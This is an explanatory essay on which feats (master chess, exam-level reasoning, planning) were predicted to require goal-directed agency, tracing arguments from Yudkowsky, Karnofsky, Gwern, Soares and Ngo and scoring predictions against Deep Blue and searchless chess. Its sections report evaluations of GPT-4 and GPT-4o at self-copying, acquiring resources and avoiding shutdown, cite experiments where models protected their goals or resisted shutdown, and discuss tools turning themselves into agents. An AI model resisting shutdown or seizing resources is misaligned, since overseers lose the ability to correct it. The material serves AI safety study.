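# Which cognitive feats were predicted to need goal-directed agency and turned out not to

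## What goal-directed agency means and how the predictions are judged

Goal-directed agency means choosing actions for the results they are expected to bring, as a person does when walking to the station to catch a train. For decades, people who wrote about artificial intelligence argued that only machines with this property could achieve certain intellectual feats, including master-level chess, general reasoning in language, mathematical proof and good planning. In the early 2020s, language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, began to do several of these things while showing little sign of having goals.

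GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, illustrates the puzzle. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 163 on the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, or about the 88th percentile of human candidates. OpenAI had also let a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, test whether early versions could copy themselves to new computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Because GPT-4 can only produce text, the evaluators put it inside a simple program that ran its commands, showed it the output and let it delegate work to copies of itself. Even with this help, the early versions were ineffective at these tasks.

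GPT-4o, that model's 2024 successor, showed the same gap. OpenAI gave it the relevant tools and 100 trials at tasks of the same kind, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a 0% success rate. In most trials the model completed only parts of the task, such as creating a login key. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who checked them found faults such as a web server with the right interface and no language model behind it. Humans who can pass the LSAT can usually also complete an errand of several steps. Whether the gap in machines counts against the old predictions depends on what the predictors meant by agency, which varied.

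### Four senses of agency

A system is *trained on outcomes* if its training rewarded results rather than only supplying examples to copy. It does *internal search* if, while working, it compares options by where they would lead. This is close to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls consequentialist cognition, which Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. A system shows *persistent pursuit* if it keeps returning to a target when obstacles appear, regardless of who set the target. It has *goals of its own* if it pursues something that stays the same when its instructions change.

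A route planner shows that a system can have one of these properties with little or none of the others. The program stores a map as a network of junctions, with a travel time for every road between them. To find the fastest way to the airport, it starts from the driver's position and repeatedly extends the quickest partial route so far by one more road, until the quickest partial route ends at the airport. This is pure internal search, but a programmer wrote the procedure, so the program needed no training on outcomes. It also has no goals of its own, because it plans a route to whatever destination the driver enters. A planner that displays one route and stops has no persistent pursuit, though a version that recalculates after every wrong turn has a little. Writers on AI safety use the term *tool AI* for systems like the first version, which compute and display an answer and leave the action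 to people.

Other simple machines combine these features differently. A program can learn the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Arbital points out that such a program may contain no model of what happens when the paddle moves, and may just repeat what won before. It is trained on outcomes but does not search. A thermostat has no training or search, but it brings the room back to twenty degrees every time somebody opens a window.

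Recent research on AI agents draws similar distinctions. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as separate from intelligence and propose to measure it along three dimensions. "Goal persistence" is nearly the same as persistent pursuit. "Preference rigidity", the tendency to keep the same preferences whatever the task requires, is somewhat like having goals of its own. "Independent operation" is how far a system proceeds without checking back with a person. They object that most tests of AI agents count completed tasks and so confuse agency with intelligence. Each dimension comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale that runs from systems that only react to systems that sustain self-directed agency across contexts. It grades persistence separately, starting with a system that abandons its task at once.

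Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to pull ability and agency apart by experiment. They asked how much of the ability a model has it actually uses for the goal it receives, and scored this as:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and may measure every block as often as it likes with an inexact ruler. The researchers first tested how well the model measures a block when that is its only task, then used the result to work out how tall its towers should be. If random choice would give towers of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17, and its real towers average 16, then its goal-directedness is one half. Most of the eight models they tested in the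 spring of 2025 scored below 1, the score for full use of their skill, often because they stopped measuring too soon when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Another test, in which the tower collapsed at a set height and the model could rebuild it or give up, came closer to measuring persistent pursuit. The results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026, because the team had to leave out the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

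Some philosophers doubt that such measurements can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, start from a common definition, on which a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its behaviour well. Their example is a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, and aimless wandering looks the same as a search. If the mouse runs to the cheese, an observer still cannot tell whether it was after this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. They argue that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, because a researcher who trains a detector on examples of goal-directed systems must still decide where one goal stops and a more specific one begins.

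The objection applies to some of the four senses more than others. Anyone with the training records can check whether a system was trained on outcomes, and reading the code of a hand-written program shows whether it uses internal search. Internal search is much harder to establish in a neural network. Whether a system has goals of its own is hardest to establish, because good behaviour fits too many explanations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objectives may still look helpful if helpful behaviour serves those objectives.

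### How the models are made

All the language models discussed here begin as a *base model*. Developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjust it to assign a higher probability to whatever piece of text came next. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion of these pieces, or tokens, for the base model behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The right answer is always what the writer of the text wrote, so the training doesn't reward the model for achieving any result in the world. It doesn't aim to produce agency in any of the four senses. It may still produce one of them, internal search, because much human writing records people working towards goals, and a system that imitates a planner well enough must, as Arbital notes, represent planning somewhere inside itself.

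A base model continues text and does not reliably follow requests. If someone types in a question, it may reply with more questions, as on an exam sheet. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the network to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.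 This method adds training on outcomes only in a thin sense, because the reward depends on how much a rater would like a single reply, not on what happens afterwards.

With a *reasoning model* the outcome counts for much more. DeepSeek took its base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer can mark automatically. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for laying out the text in the required format, and nobody marked the reasoning in between. The training then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

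advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all have the correct format, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the correct attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. During training, its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternative approaches. This step therefore fully adds training on outcomes, and it makes something like internal search visible in the model's written reasoning. It also adds limited persistence, since the model returns to a problem after a failed approach, but only until the answer is complete. The tone of this reasoning is poor evidence that the model has goals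 of its own. The first version tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, and the later one says "I" more often because DeepSeek, with its users in mind, trained it on examples rewritten to do so.

An *agent* is a model in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, the model picks one, the program carries it out and reports the result, and the model picks again. In 2023, evaluators put a finished model in this loop without specially training it for the purpose. Developers now train models inside the loop. In *T1* (2026), a model began at 43.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Imitating demonstrations raised its score to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks raised it to 64.0%, so about three quarters of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The loop lets a model keep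 pursuing a goal, and training on long tasks makes it more likely to do so. The user still sets the goal. Neither the loop nor the training is meant to give the model goals of its own, although Boddy and Joseph cite several experiments in which models protected their existing goals or resisted being shut down.

### Why a base model is the cleanest test

If a base model can perform a feat, the feat does not require being rewarded for results or having a loop in which to persist, because a base model has neither. A base model is also unlikely to have goals of its own, since it will continue any text in any voice. That leaves hidden internal search as the only open possibility. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the base model with the version further trained on human feedback. Across the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the later version 74.0%, so the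 ability to pass them was present before any training with rewards.

A failure by a base model is weaker evidence, because the model may have the ability but not reliably respond to questions with answers. For this reason, OpenAI thought a comparison on the essay questions would be unfair to the base model.

If a 2026 agent proves a theorem, the success alone doesn't show which of the agent's properties or stages of training were needed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and work in open environments as the marks of current agents, and observes that earlier systems had each of these and only the combination is new. Training also combines several methods. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes a typical sequence of imitation, human feedback, reinforcement learning on reasoning and reinforcement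 learning on agent tasks.

Even the label "base model" has become less reliable, because developers now insert a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the later tuning. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, note that ordinary pretraining text contains almost no records of agents at work, and they add more than a million such records, containing about 30 million tool uses. In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about 30% of the midtraining budget goes to coding and agent data and another 40% to reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes midtraining as a way to instil habits such as checking, backtracking and setting subgoals, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. A model fresh from midtraining has still only imitated, but some of what it imitated was the behaviour of agents that reward had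 shaped, so older base models are better evidence. Some earlier models have a milder form of the same problem. DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books for its 2024 base model, and still found many answers from OpenAI's models among them.

### Scoring a prediction

A prediction published before the event is stronger evidence of what its author believed than a later statement such as "I would have expected this to need agency", partly because memory is unreliable. People who felt no surprise also had little reason to write anything, so later statements make the belief look more common than it was.

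Predictions also differ in strength. If a writer said that a feat was impossible without agency, one clear counterexample refutes the claim. A claim that the feat was unlikely without agency can survive a counterexample but becomes less credible. Suppose one person gave a feat a 10% chance of arriving without agency and another gave it 60%. If it does arrive that way, the observation is six times as probable on the second view as on the first (a likelihood ratio of six). This favors the second view, though the first person said nothing false. A prediction that agents will achieve a feat first is wrong if a system without agency achieves it before them, even if agents later do it better.

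Many famous predictions are about understanding or general intelligence rather than goals. For example, a writer might have held that good translation requires understanding, or that some game requires general intelligence. A system without goals that does the task may show that the writer was wrong about those requirements, but not about goals, since the writer made no claim about them.

The remaining step is to find the least agentic system that performed the feat and to check how well it did so. A program that beats club players does not test a forecast about world-champion play. The result also depends on what the forecaster meant by agency. A chess program that searches millions of positions is a strong counterexample if the forecaster meant having goals of its own, but not if they meant internal search.

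Five verdicts are possible:

- **Refuted:** a system without the relevant kind of agency did the feat, at the level the prediction named.
- **Partly refuted:** such a system did some of the feat, or did it at a lower level, or lacked only some of the kinds of agency that the author had in mind.
- **Upheld so far:** every system that has done the feat had the relevant kind of agency.
- **Cannot be scored:** the prediction is too vague, or nobody can establish whether the system has the property in question.
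- **Never actually claimed:** later writers remember the prediction, but the record contains only a different claim or none.

A prediction judged "upheld so far" may lack a counterexample only because nobody has tried to build one. Once agents work well, developers have little commercial reason to find out whether a less agentic system could have done the same job.

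## The arguments that hard thinking requires goals

Most forecasts that some feat would need an agent followed from a few general arguments about thinking. Yudkowsky gave one of the bluntest in an early essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*. Against an imagined proposal for a machine that has no goals and only answers questions, he objected that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". He argued that the machine has to choose what to learn, which observations matter and which of the many possible answers to give. Almost every way of filling a computer's memory would produce a machine that chooses badly, so one that chooses well must in some sense be aiming at something.

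This leaves open how long the aim has to last. Someone doing a crossword aims to find the right word for eleven across and forgets it a minute later. If hard thinking needs only brief aims like that, it requires internal search but not persistent pursuit, let alone a thinker with goals of its own.

### Tools that plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, quoted Yudkowsky's objection in 2012 and found it vague. He was writing a long critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, and *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part about tools and agents. His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several possible routes and shows the driver the best one. He then compared the instructions inside two kinds of program:

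- A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given the data it has. It then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the best alternatives.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought they could separate the two in nearly all existing software. IBM's quiz program Watson gave its answers aloud on television, but could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky concluded that people should expect general AI to arrive as a tool unless someone showed otherwise. A deeper premise was that intelligence always consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them, but he called this an intuition in which he was not highly confident.

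Like any route planner, a tool of this kind does plenty of internal search but doesn't persistently pursue anything and has no goals of its own. Karnofsky also answered people who thought tools would turn into agents on the way to general intelligence. Some expected general AI to come from a program that rewrites itself. He replied that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others pointed out that a tool needs data, and that gathering data is a way of acting. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, tell the user what to collect and why.

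Karnofsky had sketched a program that runs through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky replied, also in 2012, that a hard problem has far too many possible actions to check, so the program needs some way of choosing which ones to consider. His example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions by looking ahead in their head, so people studied the structure of the puzzle and invented a new algorithm. A planner that outdoes humanity on problems like this would also have to do original research and write its own programs. It would need a model of the world, a way of working out what the user wants and a method for choosing promising ideas. An agent needs the same parts, and Yudkowsky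 thought the two would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior.

Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying the answer was a harmless last step. A chess computer that recommends a pawn move can justify it only with a tree of billions of positions, which no player can check. If the designers reward the program for explanations that people understand and that turn out to be true, they are training it to optimize its effect on people. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

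This is a good argument that a powerful planner would be complicated and possibly dangerous, but a weaker one that it must have goals of its own. Karnofsky's tool had included search from the start, and a planner that does research mainly needs subgoals it can drop once it has an answer, such as finding out whether some shortcut works. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human planner that does not improve itself. His point about existing software was stronger. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for human approval, so Karnofsky had overstated how much software only gives advice.

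Stuart Armstrong offered a variation on this argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The tool is one of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create agents, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. The argument assumes that the tool already plans extremely well. If the argument works, excellent planning comes before agency and helps bring it about, rather than requiring it.

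Karnofsky later gave up some of his position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he now took the risks of advanced AI more seriously, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains why. Reinforcement learning had persuaded him that an effective agent might be much easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. He had also expected that people could generally see how a program reaches its conclusions, but deep learning made this look very hard. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He changed his mind mostly because AI researchers didn't make the argument he expected. He had assumed that experts had strong arguments against Yudkowsky's worries and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. But after the philosopher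 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought wide attention to the subject in 2014, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use it. This suggests that the distinction mattered little to experts at the time, but it hardly bears on whether a tool can think well.

### Why agents might think better

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons to expect agents to beat tools. The first is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time that a trading program needs for each decision, then speeding up everything else can at most double the pace:

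maximum speed-up = 1 / (human share of the time)

As the software gets faster, the human takes up a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain from removing the human. Customers also tend to want the result rather than help getting it, just as a driver with good directions would still prefer to be at the destination already.

Gwern's economic argument explains why companies would build agents, and events have supported it. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum discussion, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI but judged that Gwern was winning, because people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could. But the language models could already do at least some of the thinking before companies turned them into agents, so the rush to build agents doesn't show that the thinking needed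 agency.

Gwern's second reason is that even a system that only answers questions has to learn, and learning goes better when the learner makes choices. The system can choose which parts of an input to examine and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to study and ask for new ones. A program can choose the design of the network, and a system with access to the world can run experiments. Gwern counts all of these choices as actions, and the methods that learn to act well in a game can also learn to make these choices well.

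A learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a sensor fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a learner must find that limit to within one degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs about ten, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. Gwern cites a general result for simple problems: the number of examples needed to reach an error of size *e* grows like 1/*e* when the examples are random and like log(1/*e*) when the learner picks them.

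Choosing what to try matters even more when successes are rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a record of its movements may contain no successful grip to learn from. A learner that can try its best guess, see how it fails and try again will eventually grip the cup. Records of expert behaviour can also lack important examples. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from these records may never see a disaster or how to recover from one. The argument predicts similar gaps in language models, which learn from what people wrote down.

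Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can decide to do nothing except answer questions, and it is then a tool. Everything a tool can do is therefore also open to an agent, and the best option in a larger set is never worse than the best option in a smaller set that it contains:

best performance of an agent ≥ best performance of a tool

Gwern argues that an agent AI is at least as intelligent as a tool AI under two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile where action does. Gwern adds that a reader could accept all this and still believe the two are equally intelligent.

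The proof shows that the freedom to act cannot hurt an ideal learner, but not that any feat requires it. The proof also compares the best that each kind of system could ever do, while developers have limited time and money. Gwern concedes that the more agentic designs are harder to build, can need much more computing power in training and sometimes use data less efficiently, and even calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. So on a given budget, a tool may well achieve a feat before an agent does.

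Another difficulty is that Gwern defines action broadly enough to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Modern language models rely on attention throughout, including base models, which are not trained on outcomes. Counting attention as agency leaves hardly any tools to compare with agents, but if it isn't agency, many of the successes in the essay were achieved by well-designed tools. Some of the choices are also made outside the finished system. A search program may select a network's design and training examples, but the resulting network is fixed and only produces answers.

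Gwern's argument supports the claim that, given equal resources and enough time, systems that choose their own data and experiments should outperform systems that do not. A tool passing an exam is not evidence against that claim. It would count against the claim if tools kept level with agents for years in a field where developers seriously tried both. Gwern mentions that K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

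### Planning as the useful part

Arbital's page on consequentialist cognition argues that humans have had a large effect on the world mainly because they can imagine a future and work out how to bring it about, often across unrelated subjects. For example, a person can choose a chess move to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and drive it to the supermarket for milk. An AI with a comparable effect would have to solve the same problems, so designers who remove this ability for safety may also remove most of the AI's usefulness. Many proposals for an AI that only answers questions run into this difficulty, because they involve asking it for plans that people then carry out.

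Arbital distinguishes two ways in which behaviour can depend on its consequences. An explicit consequentialist searches internally, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. A pseudo-consequentialist behaves as if it did this but makes no predictions. Spiders weave webs that catch flies because ancestors with better webs left more offspring, and neither the spider nor natural selection has to predict that a web will catch flies. A Pong program that repeats what won before is also a pseudo-consequentialist.

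The difference shows when circumstances change. Natural selection did not adjust at once when people began to use birth control, because human genes reflect what led to children in the past. A rat that has learned a maze will make the old turns after someone moves the walls, until it relearns the maze. So pseudo-consequentialism can produce impressive designs, but the results depend on the future resembling the past. Success only on familiar problems is therefore poor evidence that a system is searching, while success on problems unlike any it has met is better evidence, if an observer can establish that they are new.

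The Arbital page adds that any sufficiently strong optimization may end up producing explicit consequentialism. Its example is natural selection, which optimized only for reproduction and eventually produced humans, who plan. The example shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often to expect it. Evolution also produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which all work without foresight, and millions of species that do not plan as people do. The page presents the point as a worry and says that attempts to avoid consequentialism are harder than they sound but not doomed.

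Arbital's claim that a system which imitates a planner must represent planning internally matters most for language models. The claim looks too strong for familiar cases, since a program could reproduce thousands of stored chess openings without looking one move ahead. It is much more plausible when the system has to imitate the planner in new situations, where it has no stored answer to copy. Even then, a system can represent a plan without adopting it. A crime novelist, for example, has to work out how to poison a duke and get away with it, but doesn't intend to poison anyone.

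Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought this separation would break down for original research. Karnofsky wrote up their late 2022 debate about it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They imagined a much larger successor to GPT-3 that learns to imitate a safety researcher called Alice, with about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to point it at the task. At first it picks up shallow regularities, such as her favourite colour or her tendency to examine one neuron in a network after another. These are no longer enough to predict her when she has examined all the neurons and has to decide what to do next. On Soares's account, the model can then predict her only if it has absorbed habits like asking what the project is for, removing obstacles and keeping options open. Without them, he thought, it would act aimlessly, perhaps examining the first neuron again.

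Soares thought it about 85% likely that the model would learn such habits well before it learned Alice's reluctance to do terrible things, and would keep applying them to goals that were no longer hers. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. They agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe, but disagreed about which of her traits a model learns first and how well each carries over to new situations. A model that writes competent summaries of known work doesn't settle the disagreement, because Soares's claim is about research that goes beyond anything in the training data.

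### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated these questions online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Soares moderated. At the start of the transcript, Yudkowsky asks readers not to present any one point in it as his main idea, because what he argues depends on where the other person gets stuck. The argument about cars is therefore one he made to Ngo, not a summary of his views.

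Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He did not find it implausible that people would build AI that understands the world much better than humans do and is much less agentic. Yudkowsky answered by analogy that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. Developers who train a system to drive red cars also give it the ability to drive blue ones, whether they want to or not.

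To apply this to thinking, Yudkowsky needed to show that solving problems and pursuing goals are as similar as the two cars. He reasoned that a hard problem contains many smaller ones. A training process could find a separate trick for each, but it would probably first find patterns that work for many of them. He thought these patterns centred on a search for inputs whose results score highly, and such a search is as useful for influencing the world as for answering a question. As evidence, he pointed out that evolution favoured human ancestors who were good at things like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and that the resulting abilities also let people build nuclear power plants.

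Ngo thought the human case was misleading. People evolved in environments where they constantly had to survive, while developers can train a network on mathematics or science. The human genome is also too small to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world again. This made it important for people to be good at pursuing and learning new things, whereas a network can keep what it learned in training. Yudkowsky accepted both differences. Ngo therefore expected that a system will tend to lack abilities that its training never rewarded. For example, an AI might reason superbly about an experiment for a few days and then lose track of what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to remember its purpose for a month.

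Ngo also pointed out that the visual cortex recognizes a cat without searching for a high-scoring result. Yudkowsky replied that no animal consists only of a visual cortex, and that something in a cat has to find the movements that catch the mouse. But he granted that it is hard to identify the part that does the searching. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and the adjusted patterns later work together because of that history. This is close to Arbital's pseudo-consequentialism, and it complicates both positions. Behaviour can be well aimed even when no part of the system looks ahead, and someone who inspects the parts one at a time may not notice that the whole is aimed at anything.

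Neither man could show directly how much the two skills overlap. Yudkowsky argued that people who do not know what proving a theorem involves will think it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo saw the opposite bias in people who do not know how abilities work, who tend to assume that abilities found together in humans belong together. Yudkowsky agreed that this also happens, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

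His argument is about ability, not motive. On his view, a system that can drive red cars should be able to drive blue ones, even if it never has and doesn't want to. A language model that pursues nothing when left alone is therefore no counterexample, and a fairer test is to give it a goal and see how well it pursues it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed at copying themselves or acquiring resources, which counted against the argument at their level of ability because they largely lacked the skill it predicted they would have. Later models improved considerably once developers trained them in a loop with tools. This would be expected if the skills are closely related, but also if the training simply taught the models a new skill.

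Yudkowsky hedged the argument in ways that affect how to score it. He said that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little", and that people could in principle build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He expected only that the first such system to come out of ordinary training would drive both, and he reminded Ngo that much of his concern was about "what happens first". He agreed that existing systems already beat humans at quite a few tasks without a search general enough to even try to take over the world. He worried less about systems at the level of a "village idiot" than about those at Einstein's level. He also made exceptions for some subjects, including formal theorem proving.

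One system that does something clever without goals therefore does not refute Yudkowsky's view, and feats at the level of a good student are only a weak test of it. Timing is a better test. It would count against the shared core if systems did a kind of work for years before any of them could pursue goals competently, and in its favour if both abilities arrived together. Yudkowsky said he would learn "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if problems he took to be searches for high-scoring inputs turned out not to be. Ngo said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had been unable to get language models to reason without first training them by reinforcement learning in complex environments.

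## Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat anyone in the world. He thought a program might manage it, but that it would have general intelligence and be "just as temperamental as people". If someone offered it a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

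He thought real intelligence depends on the ability to "jump out of the system", which means looking at a task from outside instead of only following its rules. He argued that the best chess would require this ability, and that nobody could restrict a program with it to playing chess. For the first claim he relied partly on Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong player. Experiments had shown that experts choose a move by quickly recognizing what kind of position they face. The programs of the 1970s instead looked ahead through huge numbers of moves, and they played like good amateurs. Hearst concluded that programs without this kind of recognition would never match the best humans.

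Hofstadter's answer was a flat "no", but he listed it among his "Questions and Speculations" and warned that his opinions might change. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found the prediction far-fetched even in 1979. Still, the prediction is unusually easy to score because it specifies both a level of play and a kind of agency, that of a program with goals of its own, which would rather discuss poetry than do what people ask.

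### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It chose its moves by a method called minimax, which assumes that each side will play its best move:

- If the program is to move, a position is worth as much as the best position it can reach next.
- If the opponent is to move, it is worth as much as the worst position (for the program) that the opponent can reach next.
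- Where the program stops looking ahead, a formula scores the position from features such as material and the safety of the king.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of the positions it would otherwise have to examine. Suppose it has calculated that a rook move will leave it at least half a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It then examines a knight move, and the first reply it checks wins the program's queen. It can reject the knight move at once, because the opponent's other replies could only lower that move's score.

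Deep Blue did this on 480 special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two a second. Deep Blue's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), also credit its deeper search of some lines, its complex scoring formula and a database of grandmaster games. The engineers took the formula's terms from chess books and added more to cover the known weaknesses of computers. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the chess knowledge of the people who wrote such formulas eventually limited this type of engine.

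This is a very pure form of internal search, but it compares only chess moves and considers only chess positions as outcomes. Its tree doesn't include the prize money, the audience or the power switch, so it could not prefer one state of them to another. Its aim on the board also came entirely from its instructions. If the engineers had reversed the sign of the scoring formula, the same search would have looked just as thoroughly for losing moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* that human players often try to intimidate each other and that this has no effect on computers. Deep Blue did show a little persistent pursuit, because it returned to its target after every setback, but only until the game ended.

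Deep Blue also lacked the general intelligence that Hofstadter expected. Davis observed that it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is. Chess programs reached the title without passing any critical point. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott attributed their progress to many small improvements.

Hofstadter had conceded the point about chess a year earlier. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of a match that Kasparov went on to win, he made his best-known remark on the subject, "My God, I used to think chess required thought". The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reports him adding that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. He mostly held to this view after the 1997 match. In 2007 he said that he would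 not have predicted that such a boring kind of program would beat the champion, and that the program had nothing like human thoughts. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in a 2013 profile that Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* excerpts. By 2014 he called his prediction "dead wrong". In a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, he named Kasparov's defeat as the first in a series of events that had overturned his beliefs about what computers could do.

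The prediction that the best chess would require a program with goals of its own is **refuted**. Deep Blue had no interests outside the board, but it did what Hofstadter had said only a temperamental general intelligence could do. This refutes only the first step of his argument, that the best chess requires general intelligence. Because Deep Blue was not generally intelligent, its success doesn't show whether a general intelligence would have interests of its own.

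After the 1996 match, Davis defended a deeper version of the claim. He argued that Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find and exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses. Kasparov's loss in the 1997 rematch undercut that example. Davis had already said that his main point would survive a stronger program because a reasoner who can abstract adapts far better to new problems, which may well be true but is no longer a prediction about chess.

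### Playing without a search program

Deep Blue left open whether strong chess needs search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They first released the work under the title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, judge every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This produced about 15 billion judgements. Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted into a chance of winning:

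win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score))

A lead of one pawn, or a score of 100, comes to about 59%.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these percentages. The largest version had 270 million parameters. During training, the network never played a game or received a reward for winning. To choose a move, a short program uses the network to rate every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

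The network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as DeepMind's engine AlphaZero solved with search. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the positions had appeared in the training data.

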